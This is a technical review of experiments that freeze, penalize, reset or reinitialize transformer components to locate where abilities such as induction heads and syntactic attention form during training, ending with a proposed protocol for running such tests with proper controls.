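In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained three altered versions of a LLaMA-style transformer. In Frozen-QK, all query and key weights keep their random starting values while everything else learns. In Frozen-MLP, all MLP weights stay random instead. MixiT fixes the attention pattern itself rather than a set of weights, replacing each head's pattern with a fixed random matrix. Each token therefore gathers information from the same positions in the same proportions whatever the text contains.

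Two of their tasks need induction heads. In the retrieval task, the network reads up to 30 key-value pairs, then sees one of the keys again and must give its value. The $k$-hop task chains up to 16 induction steps, each starting from the token the previous step found. A third task, memorizing 262,144 arbitrary associations, needs no lookup in the text.

| Version | Retrieval | $k$-hop | Memorization |
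|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 99.99% | 100% |
| Frozen-MLP | 100% | 99.89% | 19% |
| Frozen-QK | 97.01% | 96.73% | 69% |
| MixiT | 11.24% | 48.58% | 67% |

Networks with random query and key weights solve both induction tasks almost as well as ordinary ones. In one trained Frozen-QK network, Dong and colleagues found the familiar circuit of a previous-token head and an induction head.

MixiT's failure shows that the attention pattern has to depend on the text. Its retrieval score is close to that of guessing. If the number of pairs is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 30, a random pick from the values in the sequence is right about 13% of the time. MixiT seems to get no further than Singh's networks do on their plateau, where they limit their answers to the possible labels but can't identify the correct one.

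Among two-layer networks of equal width, Frozen-QK's retrieval accuracy declined sooner than that of the standard and Frozen-MLP networks as the number of pairs grew, though much later than MixiT's. In language modelling, Frozen-QK's loss on educational web pages was 3.16, against 3.05 for the standard transformer and 4.08 for MixiT. On Wikipedia, the gap between Frozen-QK and the standard transformer was wider, at 3.07 against 2.78.

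Frozen-MLP serves as a rough control, and the comparison favours the usual view of what each part does. Freezing the query and key weights hurts retrieval slightly more than freezing the MLPs does, while freezing the MLPs hurts memorization far more. However, the two freezes are very unequal in size. In the memorization networks, Frozen-QK removes only 8% of the weights from training and Frozen-MLP removes half. Frozen-QK still lowers memorization to 69%, which suggests that learned attention helps there too.

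No statistic pointed to the query and key weights in advance. The results are accuracies at the end of training, so they don't show whether the transition came later in Frozen-QK, as one might expect from the delays in the single-head networks.

### How random projections can still find a match

The frozen weights fix how a head projects the vectors it receives, but not the vectors themselves. Suppose the current token is $a$, with embedding $e_a$. Earlier in the text, a previous-token head has written $e_a W_V W_O$ into the position after $a$. If we leave normalization and position encoding aside, an induction head in the next layer gives that position the score

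$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,(e_a W_Q)\,(e_a W_V W_O W_K)^\top .$$

Here $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the induction head's random, frozen weights, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ are the previous-token head's trained ones. If training brings the product $W_V W_O$ to $W_Q W_K^\top$, the score becomes

$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\,\lVert e_a W_Q W_K^\top\rVert^2 ,$$

which is always positive. For a position that follows some other token $c$, the score is the dot product of $e_a W_Q W_K^\top$ and $e_c W_Q W_K^\top$, which is close to zero if the two vectors point in unrelated directions. The earlier layer has learned to write each token's identity in the form that the random weights happen to read. In Singh's transplants, a new second layer had to learn where a frozen first layer put its information. Here the adjustment goes the other way.

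The previous-token head also has random query and key weights, so other parts of the network must produce its attention pattern. These networks rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, which makes attention scores depend on the distance between tokens. Training could add a component to all the embeddings that, after the random projection, gives the highest score at a distance of one token. MLPs can change the vectors further before they reach later layers.

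This also suggests why many pairs cause trouble. The wrong keys' scores are small but not zero, and the more wrong keys there are, the more likely one is to score close to the right key. An ordinary network can separate similar keys by adjusting its query and key weights, but Frozen-QK can do so only through the embeddings and the earlier layer.

Dong and colleagues also prove that a single layer with frozen random query and key weights can approximate any continuous function in which each output depends only on current and earlier tokens, given enough heads and suitable values for the trained weights. The theorem does not show that training finds those values or that a network of practical size has enough heads.

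So relocation can happen between kinds of weight as well as between heads. A researcher who suspected that the query and key weights do the matching, and froze them to check, would see induction survive and could wrongly conclude that these weights don't do the matching in an untouched network. The circuit is in its usual place, but other weights have learned to make it work. *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) raises the same point about larger models that continued training on longer texts with all their attention matrices frozen. Their attention patterns could still change because the incoming vectors and the normalization settings kept adapting.

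### When query and key weights matter

A temporary freeze can give information about the order in which components learn that a permanent one can't. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes a small network in which some layers stayed frozen for the first 300 iterations. The query and key weights learned nothing until the second layer's output matrix, which does the copying, had learned its associations. The output matrix could learn first because random query and key weights spread attention almost evenly over the text, which is enough to show which tokens tend to go together. Good accuracy still required the query and key weights to learn afterwards. In such a network, freezing the query and key weights only during this early period should hardly delay the transition, even though they later do the matching.

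Fixing attention patterns can also be nearly harmless if the experimenter chooses the heads well. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) fixed patterns halfway through the training of a language model with 144 heads. They picked the quarter of the heads whose patterns varied least from text to text and replaced each pattern with its average, while the value and output weights continued to train. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by 0.77%. Fixing the same number of randomly chosen heads in each layer raised it by nearly twice as much.

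The control for clamping the flagged heads is well matched and has three seeds. But the flag identifies heads that are safe to clamp rather than heads where a transition happens, and the clamp was applied too late to show what the heads needed to learn early on.

A separate component can also take over a function that attention heads usually perform. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a component that copies tokens directly from the text. On one test, the rest of a 1.7-billion-parameter model had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, but the full model copied better.

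Freezing all weights of one kind is an older idea. Bogoychev (2020), in *Not all parameters are born equal*, trained Turkish–English translation models with embeddings, attention or MLPs frozen at random values. With nothing frozen, the model reached a BLEU score of 24.3 (BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, up to 100). Freezing the embeddings lowered it to 22.6, attention to 22.3 and the MLPs to 23.2. Freezing attention and the MLPs together lowered it to 4.4. Training either attention or the MLPs could apparently compensate for much of the effect of freezing the other, but training only the embeddings was not enough.

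That substitution needed spare capacity. In a model with much narrower embeddings, freezing attention lowered the score from 22.9 to 16.2. A freeze that has little effect in a large network may therefore greatly reduce performance in a small one.

### Penalizing attention between grammatically linked words

An experimenter can also let all the weights learn but penalize the attention pattern they would normally produce. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues did this in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) with BERT, a 12-layer encoder trained to predict masked words. During training, some of BERT's heads specialize in grammatical links. For example, one may attend from a verb to its object and another from a noun to its adjective. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they take the best head for each type of link and count how often its strongest attention connects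 a word to the word it grammatically depends on.

The structure appears abruptly, at a similar time in each of three seeds, as the loss starts to drop steeply. Grammatical ability follows shortly afterwards. BLiMP measures this ability with pairs of sentences such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". The score is how often the model gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%.

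To find out whether the ability depends on the structure, they added a penalty to the loss:

$$L_{\text{total}} = L+\lambda\sum_{(i,j)}\gamma(i,j), \qquad \gamma(i,j)=\max_{\text{heads}}\alpha_{ij}+\max_{\text{heads}}\alpha_{ji} .$$

The sum covers all pairs of grammatically linked words, $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention from word $i$ to word $j$, and each maximum covers every head in every layer. Because of the maximum, the pattern can't escape the penalty by moving. If the strongest head gives it up and another adopts it, the penalty applies to the new head. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the pattern and a negative one encourages it. After 100,000 steps, the averages over three seeds were:

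| Syntactic attention | Loss | BLiMP | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 69% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 59% |

When the pattern was suppressed throughout training, neither the jump in syntactic attention nor the later jump in grammatical ability clearly appeared. Longer training did not close the gap on BLiMP. At 300,000 steps, the suppressed models scored 62% and the untouched models 75%, although scores varied considerably between seeds. By then, the suppressed models had nearly caught up on GLUE, an average score over several language-understanding tasks after fine-tuning.

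The models with encouraged attention are useful as a control, though they were probably not meant as one. Their loss was even higher than that of the suppressed models, so changing the objective in either direction raises the loss. But their BLiMP score did not fall, so the suppressed models' drop in grammatical ability is unlikely to be just a general effect of adding a term to the objective.

Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar, but the suppressed models still scored 67%, well above chance, so they must have learned some grammar by other means. The usual abrupt gain in grammatical ability did seem to require the pattern. Observing finished models would have missed this, because across 25 BERT models that differed only in their seed, stronger syntactic attention did not correlate with better grammar.

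### What the suppressed models learned, and when the penalty came off

The suppressed models' loss also dropped abruptly, at about step 6,000, earlier than in ordinary models. Chen and colleagues attribute this drop to an alternative strategy that relies on the wider context instead of grammatical neighbours. To test this, they hid a word in short stretches of text of varying length. Suppressed models improved first on the longest stretches and then on progressively shorter ones. Ordinary models seemed to improve on all lengths together, though the saved checkpoints may have been too far apart to show an order. The suppressed models' attention also depended less on how close a word was.

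With the new strategy, the model reduces the loss in a different way and does not learn part of the grammatical ability. This differs from relocation, in which another part of the model does the same job.

Chen and colleagues then removed the penalty at different times. Removing it after 3,000 steps made the syntactic transition earlier and larger than in models trained without the penalty. It also gave a slightly lower loss at 100,000 steps, but not at 300,000. Removing the penalty around step 6,000, while the alternative strategy was emerging, produced the worst models on every measure. Later removal increasingly delayed and weakened the syntactic transition, until no clear jump remained, but it harmed the models' overall quality less than removal at step 6,000.

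Lost training time doesn't explain these results, because Chen and colleagues found similar ones when they compared all models exactly 50,000 steps after release. The jump in grammatical ability also came after the onset of syntactic attention however much they shifted that onset, which supports a link between the two.

They suggest that the dip at step 6,000 occurs because a transition is a bad time to change the objective, but this explanation is less certain. The learning rate was still warming up over the first 10,000 steps, so later releases in that period also coincided with larger updates. Repeating the experiment with a shorter warmup would show whether the worst time for release depends on the transition or the learning rate.

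### Penalties in small language models

A similar penalty can show whether a transition leads to a later change. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, studied how well language models predict human reading times. People tend to read less expected words more slowly, so a model's word probabilities help predict reading times. These predictions improve early in training, then peak and often get worse, even while the model gets better at predicting text.

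The peak roughly coincided with the appearance of syntactic attention and induction heads in three of the four reading datasets. Changing the batch size moved the transition, and the peak moved with it. A model without attention layers had no peak.

Aoyama and Wilcox first ablated one head at a time in five models, at five checkpoints each, to test whether removing the most specialized heads improved the fit to reading times most. In Pythia 70M, after 2 billion training tokens, a head's induction score correlated at 0.7 with the improvement from removing it. But across all 200 combinations of model, checkpoint, reading data and type of head, more than half the correlations were not significant, and they tended to have opposite signs in the Pythia and GPT-2 models.

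They report that none of the correlations remained significant after correction for the number of tests. This is puzzling because, under the usual test, a correlation of 0.7 across 48 heads has a probability of less than one in a million of arising by chance, far below the corrected threshold of 0.00025. But a few heads with extreme scores could make that test unreliable. The opposite signs are a better reason not to attribute the effect to particular heads.

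They then trained two-layer GPT-2 models with penalties. One was the syntactic penalty of Chen and colleagues, and the other was a copying penalty, which discouraged the induction pattern on repeated random sequences. Without a penalty, the transition came at about 64 million tokens. The penalties suppressed the transition rather than delaying it. Syntactic attention rose briefly and then faded almost to zero under the weaker syntactic penalty, and hardly rose under the stronger one. Induction scores stayed near zero for all 10 billion tokens of training at either strength of the copying penalty.

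The later decline in fit to reading times became smaller or disappeared, depending on the penalty and the data. On one dataset, the model with the strong syntactic penalty kept improving where the model without a penalty got worse. Syntactic penalties generally improved the final fit, but copying penalties had mixed results and sometimes made it worse. The study seems to have used one run per setting, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

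Aoyama and Wilcox measured induction on repeated random sequences, the same kind of text on which they had penalized copying, so the scores don't show whether the penalty also stopped heads from copying in ordinary text. The penalized GPT-2 models gained less from earlier text, which suggests that the penalty had some effect beyond random sequences but doesn't show how complete that effect was.

### Why a penalty is harder to assign to a place

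A freeze blocks learning in a known place but leaves the function free to move. A penalty discourages the function wherever it arises, but it acts on the whole network. With a penalty $R$, the weights $\theta_m$ of every layer $m$ can receive an additional gradient:

$$\frac{d\theta_m}{dt}=-\nabla_{\theta_m}L-\lambda\,\nabla_{\theta_m}R .$$

An attention pattern depends on its head's query and key weights and on the embeddings and all earlier layers that produce the head's input. The penalty changes all of these directly. If the transition then comes later, the cause may be the missing pattern, or the embeddings may have learned more slowly because training was also adjusting them to reduce the penalty.

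The penalty also changes the training objective, whereas freezing keeps the original loss and only reduces the number of adjustable weights. A penalized network may therefore give up some accuracy even if it could have learned the task. The high loss of the BERT models with encouraged attention is an example of this effect.

Penalties can themselves cause abrupt changes. In both GPT-2 models with a copying penalty, the benefit from earlier text dropped sharply at about 64 million tokens, when induction heads would normally have formed, and briefly became negative. Aoyama and Wilcox suggest this happened because copying began to emerge and briefly raised the penalty. Researchers who date transitions by this benefit might mistake the drop for a trace of the original transition.

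Şahin and colleagues also changed the objective when they left copyable tokens out of the loss, but they measured the effect of that change separately by leaving out the same number of random tokens instead. After 5,000 steps, the loss on held-out text was 2.67 for the ordinary model, 2.70 with random tokens left out, and 3.76 with copyable tokens left out. A comparable control for a syntactic penalty would discourage attention between unrelated words that are as far apart as the grammatically linked ones. If the model still handled grammar well under that control, its poorer grammar under the original penalty would be more clearly due to blocking the grammatical links.

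An experimenter could also test where the transition happens by applying the syntactic penalty to the heads of one layer at a time and letting its gradient reach only that layer's query and key weights. The penalty's direct effect would then be as local as that of a freeze. The pattern could still move to other layers, so the experimenter would have to measure syntactic attention in every layer.

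## Resetting and reinitializing layers after training

Freezes, clamps and penalties have to be in place before a transition happens, so each test needs a new training run. A reset needs only checkpoints from a finished run. An experimenter can load one layer's weights from an earlier checkpoint into the final network, measure the damage, and repeat this for every layer and checkpoint with little compute. Zhang and colleagues introduced the method in 2019 on image classifiers. Its weakness is that the other layers have already adapted to the removed weights.

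### Critical and ambient layers

Zhang and colleagues call a layer critical if resetting or reinitializing it, without further training, ruins the network's accuracy, and ambient if doing so barely changes it. They set no numerical threshold because most layers clearly belonged to one category or the other.

Terminology varies between papers. Zhang and colleagues replaced "ambient" with "robust" in their 2022 journal version, and *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* uses "auxiliary". Many papers also use "reset" to mean drawing new random weights, which this report calls reinitializing.

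In the digit-recognition network, only the first layer was critical when reset to step 0, and resetting the other layers did less harm the wider the network was. Such resets did more harm in similar networks trained on photographs, so layers seem to become ambient when a network has more capacity than its task requires. ResNets had critical blocks spread through the network, but their ambient blocks could be given even new random weights with little harm. This is probably because each block adds its output to a running total, as transformer layers do, and the total carries most of the information past the ambient blocks.

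The table gives error rates for two ResNets. It leaves out the first block of each stage (a group of blocks that work at the same image size).

| Network and dataset | Untouched | One block reset to step 0 (average) | All these blocks frozen from step 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8.4% | 9.8% | 11.7% |
| ResNet-152, CIFAR-10 | 8.5% | 8.7% | 9.2% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 34.7% | 38.5% | 44.4% |
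| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 31.7% | 32.4% | 35.8% |

When Zhang and colleagues reset all these blocks together after training, the deeper networks performed badly. Yet freezing the same blocks from the start raised ResNet-152's error on CIFAR-10 by only 0.6 points. Freezing them from the start let the other layers adjust during training, which a reset after training does not allow.

If a flagged layer is critical, the finished network therefore relies on it, as with an ablation, but other layers might also have been able to learn the same thing. If the layer is ambient, that is evidence against the flag, unless another layer can compensate for the flagged one.

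The amount a layer's weights changed during training did not reliably indicate whether the layer was critical. In the digit network, neither the average nor the largest weight change in a layer matched its criticality. In the convolutional network VGG16, the average change roughly matched criticality, but the largest change was misleading because it was also large for some ambient layers near the output. In ResNet-50, the correlation was weak. A statistic that adds up a layer's weight changes over training could therefore flag a layer whose learning the network hardly uses.

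### Dating a layer from its checkpoints

A sweep over checkpoints gives each layer a date. Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, describe the procedure clearly and apply it to networks that control simulated robot arms. Let $E$ be the error of the finished network and $E_\ell(\tau)$ its error after layer $\ell$ goes back to checkpoint $\tau$. With a tolerance $\epsilon$, the layer's date is

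$$\tau_\ell = \min\{\tau : E_\ell(\tau') \le E+\epsilon \ \text{ for every checkpoint } \tau' \ge \tau\}.$$

The condition has to cover every later checkpoint because resetting a layer to a later checkpoint doesn't always do less damage. In some ResNet-50 networks trained with weight decay and batch normalization, Zhang and colleagues found that returning a layer to its weights after one pass through the data did more harm than returning it to step 0. On CIFAR-10, some layers moved far from their starting weights during that first pass and later moved back toward them. The checkpoints in this study were a full pass apart, which is about 390 steps on CIFAR-10. Dating an abrupt transition would require checkpoints much closer together.

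Even with dense checkpoints, the date that resetting gives for a layer can be earlier than the transition. In the two-parameter model, training ends with $a=b=1$, so resetting $a$ to its value at time $t$ makes the product equal to $a(t)$. This reaches one half at $t=4.1$, but the product in the original run reaches one half at 4.6. With a stricter threshold of 0.9, the two times are 5.3 and 5.7. The layer's date is too early because the test combines $a(t)$ with the final value of $b$, while $b$ was still below 1 at that point in the original run.

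The sweep can also date a layer too late. Suppose further training moves the weights along the valley $ab=1$ to $a=2$ and $b=0.5$. The network's function stays the same, but returning $a$ to 1 now gives a product of 0.5 and a loss of 0.125, so the sweep would date the layer to this later drift. Something similar can happen in a transformer if two layers gradually change the residual stream directions they use to pass information.

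A sweep also examines only the parts that the finished network uses. Xu found that most of the heads that perform induction at the end of training had appeared within about the first 1% of it, but that some strong early heads had lost that role by the end. A sweep would miss the part those heads played in the transition. Exchanging weights between two checkpoints close to the transition avoids much of this problem. Janati and colleagues did this across a single update when they traced the collapse of accuracy after grokking.

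### Layers in other networks

Whether a layer is critical depends on the training method as well as the architecture. *How Do Training Methods Influence the Utilization of Vision Models?* compares 50 ResNet-50 networks with the same architecture and training images but different training methods. No layer was ambient in all of them. One convolution had an average criticality of 36%, on a scale where 100% means that the network's decisions change completely, but it reached 95% in a network trained with PixMix, an image-mixing method. Training on deliberately misleading images made more layers critical, and stronger distortions increased this effect. Three self-supervised methods instead left many ambient layers in the later stages.

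An experimenter therefore can't choose a control layer by looking up which layers were ambient in another network. One random draw isn't enough either, because the standard error between draws was as high as 45% for a few layers. The study averaged three draws for this reason.

The evidence for transformers is thinner. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) describes reinitializing one MLP at a time in a vision transformer and in a 12-layer GPT-2. Performance usually didn't collapse, except perhaps with the first MLP. This fits the ResNet results, since the residual stream bypasses each MLP. But a network can lose one skill while its overall performance holds up, so these results are weak evidence about any particular capability. To test a flag, the experimenter has to measure the skill that appeared in the transition.

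Wang (2026), in *Training, learning and inference*, measured particular skills in 13 runs of a small language model. Wang took the checkpoint at which a capability had just formed and returned each of four components to its version from just before. Accuracy fell in all 52 cases, and putting the newer version back restored the original outputs exactly. Testing at that checkpoint improves on the usual sweep at the end of training because the other components have had little time to adapt.

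It is still hard to tell from this result where the transition happened. Wang reports the direction of the changes but not their size, and the direction was the same for all four components. In the two-parameter model, too, returning either weight from its value at the transition to an earlier one lowers the product, so we would expect a fall for every component if the capability depended on all of them. We would also expect this if mixing two versions of a network generally did slight damage. Wang could have tested for such damage by returning the same component to an earlier state over an equally long stretch of training without a transition. Wang did find, much as Zhang and colleagues had, that the size of a component's update did not reliably indicate whether the network came to depend on it more or less.

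### Training on after a reset

All these experiments reset a layer and evaluate the network without further training. An experimenter can instead resume training after the reset and record whether the transition recurs, how soon, and in which part of the network. Recovery can be fast because the untouched layers guide the reset layer's retraining, as in the two-parameter model. Resets in other fields show that other factors also affect the speed of recovery.

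A reinforcement learning agent learns from rewards by trial and error, and often keeps training on past experience stored in a replay buffer. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that such agents can overfit their first experiences and then fail to learn from later ones. They updated an agent controlling a simulated walking robot 100,000 times on its first 100 data points, and it still had not recovered after almost a million new data points. In another experiment, a fresh network learned quickly from the experience that a failing agent had collected, so the agent's old weights, not its data, must have been the obstacle.

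Nikishin and colleagues found that periodically reinitializing part of an agent improved its performance. In 26 Atari games, reinitializing only the last of five layers every 20,000 steps raised the overall score from 0.38 to 0.48. In control tasks, they reinitialized whole networks every 200,000 steps, and performance often recovered within a few thousand steps. Emptying the replay buffer as well was very harmful.

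Since no trained weights survived in those agents, the stored data must explain much of the fast recovery. The agents also made 32 updates for every step in their environment, so a few thousand steps meant roughly 100,000 updates. For a flagged layer in a language model, recovery time should be counted in updates and compared with that of a control layer on the same data. If a transition happens sooner after a reset, the reason may also be only that the old weights were slowing learning.

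Another complication is that the rest of the network adapts to repeated resets. Chen, Marchisio and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Language Plasticity via Pretraining with Active Forgetting*, reinitialized the token embeddings of the 12-layer encoder RoBERTa after every 1,000 of its 125,000 updates. The loss spiked after each reset and then recovered. They then froze the rest of the network and trained new embeddings on just 5 million tokens of another language. Accuracy on a test of logical inference averaged 62.7% across languages, compared with 53.3% for a network trained without the resets.

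That was the purpose of the method, but it means recovery after the fiftieth reset is not a fair measure of recovery after the first. A test of a flagged layer should use one reset per run. The learning rate also matters, because Chen and colleagues restarted the embeddings' schedule at every reset. If that schedule had the same 10,000-update warmup as the rest of the network, the embeddings' learning rate never exceeded a tenth of its full value, which would have slowed each recovery.

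The replacement weights also matter. *All is Not Lost* (2025) simulates hardware failures that erase whole groups of layers while a language model with 500 million weights is training. Random weights worked worst, copying a neighbouring group worked much better, and averaging the two neighbouring groups worked best. Averaging is therefore the better choice for recovering from a failure, but it has a drawback for testing a flag, because it carries over what the neighbouring layers have already learned.

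Periodically reinitializing part of a network during training can also keep an ability from fading. In *Dual Process Learning*, Anand, Lepori and colleagues (2024) studied the ability to infer the role of an unknown word purely from its place in a sentence, as in "the gluck is wug". In three BERT models, this ability appeared early in training and then fell to chance. The same rise and fall occurred in a small transformer trained on an artificial version of the task, but the ability persisted when they periodically reinitialized that transformer's embeddings.

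This suggests that the decline depends on information building up in the embeddings, so they are reasonable to flag. However, each time the embeddings are redrawn, the rest of the network also gets practice with unfamiliar embeddings, which is what the test measures it on. Adding some new random embeddings throughout training, without erasing the old ones, would show how much of the effect comes from this practice.

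### Reinitializing an induction circuit

No published study seems to have reset a flagged layer to its weights from just before a capability transition, resumed training, and repeated the procedure on a control layer. Şahin and colleagues came close by reinitializing induction heads as they emerged during training, but they did not control for the damage caused by the new random weights themselves.

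Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) included such a control in *What Survives the Reset*, though they made their changes after the transition. They trained a 12-layer language model with 127 million weights on 100 million words of English, long enough for induction heads to form. Then they reinitialized the embeddings and output layer, switched to a new tokenizer, restarted the optimizer and continued training on different English text. They repeated this second phase with three seeds.

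Induction returned sooner than it appeared in a network trained from scratch, and almost always in the same heads. Across the three seeds, only four heads passed the induction test, and three of them passed it every time. When Fittschen and colleagues instead started three runs from one set of random weights, with different embeddings, tokenizers and data order, 12 different heads became induction heads and no two runs shared any. So the return to the same heads reflects the trained weights left in the network and is not evidence that induction has to happen in those heads.

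They then reinitialized further parts of the trained network before the second phase. After 30 million words, the network that kept all its trained layers had a perplexity of 70.9, against 88.4 for one trained from scratch. The table shows how much of this advantage remained.

| Also reinitialized | Advantage remaining |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% |
| Six random heads | 97% |
| Two previous-token heads | 87% |
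| Four induction heads | 71% |
| All six of these circuit heads | 59% |
| First layer | 30% |
| First layer and six random heads | 28% |
| First layer and all six circuit heads | 6% |

Losing the six circuit heads removed 41% of the advantage, while losing six random heads from the same layers removed only 3%, so the effect is specific to the circuit heads. But losing only the four induction heads left most of the advantage intact. Presumably new induction heads formed quickly because the previous-token heads were still there to provide their input. Fittschen and colleagues don't report where the new induction heads formed, so they may not have been the same four heads.

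The first layer mattered most, though it contains no previous-token or induction heads. Its MLP adds nearly the same vector at every position, and the previous-token heads rely on this constant vector to attend by position alone. Replacing the MLP's output with its average left the main previous-token head working perfectly. Setting the output to zero disabled that head and the induction head that depends on it. Searching for the layer whose loss does the most damage would therefore lead to one that neither finds nor copies the repeated token. The comparison is also uneven, because the first layer has about 8.6 million weights and six heads together have about 1.2 million. A fair control would reinitialize another whole layer.

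Two further experiments support the circuit's importance. Copying the first layer and the six heads into an otherwise random network recovered 79% of the advantage, compared with 37% for the first layer and six random heads. Layer transplants often fail because the parts no longer fit together, but here the heads were copied together with the layer they depend on. Fittschen and colleagues also wrote an equivalent circuit into a random network by hand, using measurements of the trained network but none of its weights. This recovered the whole advantage.

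All these figures depend on when they were measured. A network trained from scratch forms its own induction heads after about 15 to 30 million words, and by 300 million words the trained network's advantage had shrunk to about 1%. By then, none of the draws in the table could have made much difference. Recording when each network's induction score crossed the threshold would give a transition time for every row, which perplexity after a fixed number of words can't do.

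Trained weights don't always help a transition recur. When the first phase lasted only 1 million words, the network did worse than one trained from scratch, with perplexity 24% to 51% higher after 10 and 30 million words. Fittschen and colleagues can't explain this, though they had tuned the learning rates for networks starting from scratch. If the same thing happens when an experimenter reinitializes a layer very early in training, the half-trained layers around it could delay the transition, even if the reinitialized layer had no part in it.

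## How to run the test so that its result can be read

Induction-head formation is a good transition for a first complete test because it takes little compute in the small network that Singh and colleagues used. Their standard run of a million training sequences, or about 31,000 steps, took seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. They kept the learning rate constant, so a freeze cannot coincide with a warmup, and used plain Adam, which has no weight decay.

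The protocol below tests a claim about one head in the second layer. A claim about a whole layer would be harder to test, because induction needs both layers and neither could serve as an uninvolved control. In a two-layer network, an induction head can form only in the second layer, so relocation can happen only between heads in that layer. Testing for relocation between layers takes at least three layers. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026), the starting weights of a three-layer transformer with one head per layer determine which of several possible induction circuits emerges.

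### Choosing the head by a rule

The experimenter uses a few pilot seeds to make every choice that involves judgment: the statistic, the length of the freeze, the threshold for the transition and the length of the run. The main experiment then uses new seeds. Li (2026), in *Sampling and Curvature in First-Exit Comparisons for Momentum SGD*, took this approach to measure how long an optimizer takes to leave the region around its starting point. Li fixed the learning rates and the region's size on a separate pilot seed and recorded the hypotheses and analyses before each study. Because the main runs used only three or four seeds per network, Li treated the intervals as descriptive, not as significance tests.

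The pilot seeds have to provide a rule for choosing the head rather than a fixed head index, because the relevant head may differ from run to run. For example, the experimenter could compute the trace of each second-layer head's Hessian block every 100 steps, divide it by that head's average on the plateau, and choose the head with the highest ratio just before accuracy starts to climb. A head in this network probably has only 2,048 weights, few enough to calculate its Hessian block exactly. The control is a head drawn at random from the other seven in the layer, which have the same size and receive the same input.

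The flagged head may not stand out until the transition has begun, but the freeze should start before then. For each new seed, the experimenter therefore trains the network to the end without intervening, applies the rule, and then starts the frozen branches from an earlier saved checkpoint. This tests where the transition happens, but not whether the statistic could have predicted the location.

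### Branching every run from the same state

All branches must start with the same weights, optimizer averages and position in the learning-rate schedule, and must receive the same batches in the same order. In Li's experiments, the number of times each batch was reused affected when the networks left the region, even though the distribution of gradients for a single step at any given weights was the same in every case. Reusing each batch about four times made all four networks leave sooner on average than drawing a fresh batch each time, though only slightly in one of them. Reusing each batch about fifty times made the networks leave later.

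Let $T_0$ be the transition time of the untouched run and $K$ the length of the freeze. Each seed then needs these branches:

| Branch | What the experimenter does | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched, run twice | Nothing | Gives $T_0$ and the difference between two supposedly identical runs |
| Flagged freeze | Freezes the flagged head for $K$ steps | Measures the effect of the flagged head |
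| Control freeze | Freezes the control head for $K$ steps | Measures the effect of freezing any head |
| Pause | Freezes the whole network for $K$ steps | Gives the delay from lost training time alone |
| Unreleased freezes | Freezes the flagged or the control head until the run ends | Distinguishes a failure from a delay |

The second untouched run is worth doing because Xu's networks sometimes grokked thousands of steps apart even with the same seed. The pause run is hardly necessary, because if the learning rate is constant and the batches pause too, the transition must come at exactly $T_0+K$. One such run is still a good check on the code, since any other result means that something kept changing during the pause or that the computer does not reproduce runs exactly.

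The flagged and control freezes each need three windows, set relative to the seed's own $T_0$. If $T_0$ were 10,000 steps and $K$ were 3,000, the windows could be steps 5,000 to 8,000, 8,500 to 11,500, and 12,000 to 15,000. This varies both where and when the freeze is applied, as Touchent and de la Clergerie's freezes did. Whether the transition happens before the freeze ends is the most informative observation in the middle window. Freezing in the last window can't change a transition that has already happened, but it tests whether freezing a working head does damage by itself.

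A very short freeze would probably miss the learning that matters. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), masking 95% of the training samples during the 100 steps in which a language model's induction heads emerged did not stop induction from developing. The samples that influenced induction most were spread evenly over the whole run. If a head learns gradually for thousands of steps before the loss drops, a freeze before the drop may delay the transition more than a freeze during it.

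### Keeping the frozen weights still

Setting a head's gradient to zero doesn't freeze it under AdamW. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw*, the optimizer updates each weight by

$$\theta_t = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_{t-1}-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon},$$

where $\lambda$ is the weight decay, and $\hat m_t$ and $\hat v_t$ are the corrected running averages of the gradient and its square. The first term shrinks the weight whatever the gradient is. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1.0, as in some grokking experiments, a weight keeps only $0.999^{1000}\approx 37\%$ of its value after 1,000 steps. An experimenter who believed the head was frozen would in fact have been gradually erasing it.

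The second term also keeps moving the weight, because the running average of past gradients takes time to fade. With the usual settings of 0.9 and 0.999 for the two averages, the remaining drift is about

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\left(\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{0.999}}\right)^{k}\approx 9$$

times the last step before the freeze. That is small compared with thousands of steps of training, so weight decay is usually the greater danger.

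Touchent and de la Clergerie froze layers by zeroing gradients, but their weight decay was only 0.00001. Over the roughly 3,200 steps of their longest freeze, this would have shrunk the layers by about 3% at most, even in versions of AdamW that don't multiply the decay by the learning rate. That shrinkage is unlikely to explain their results.

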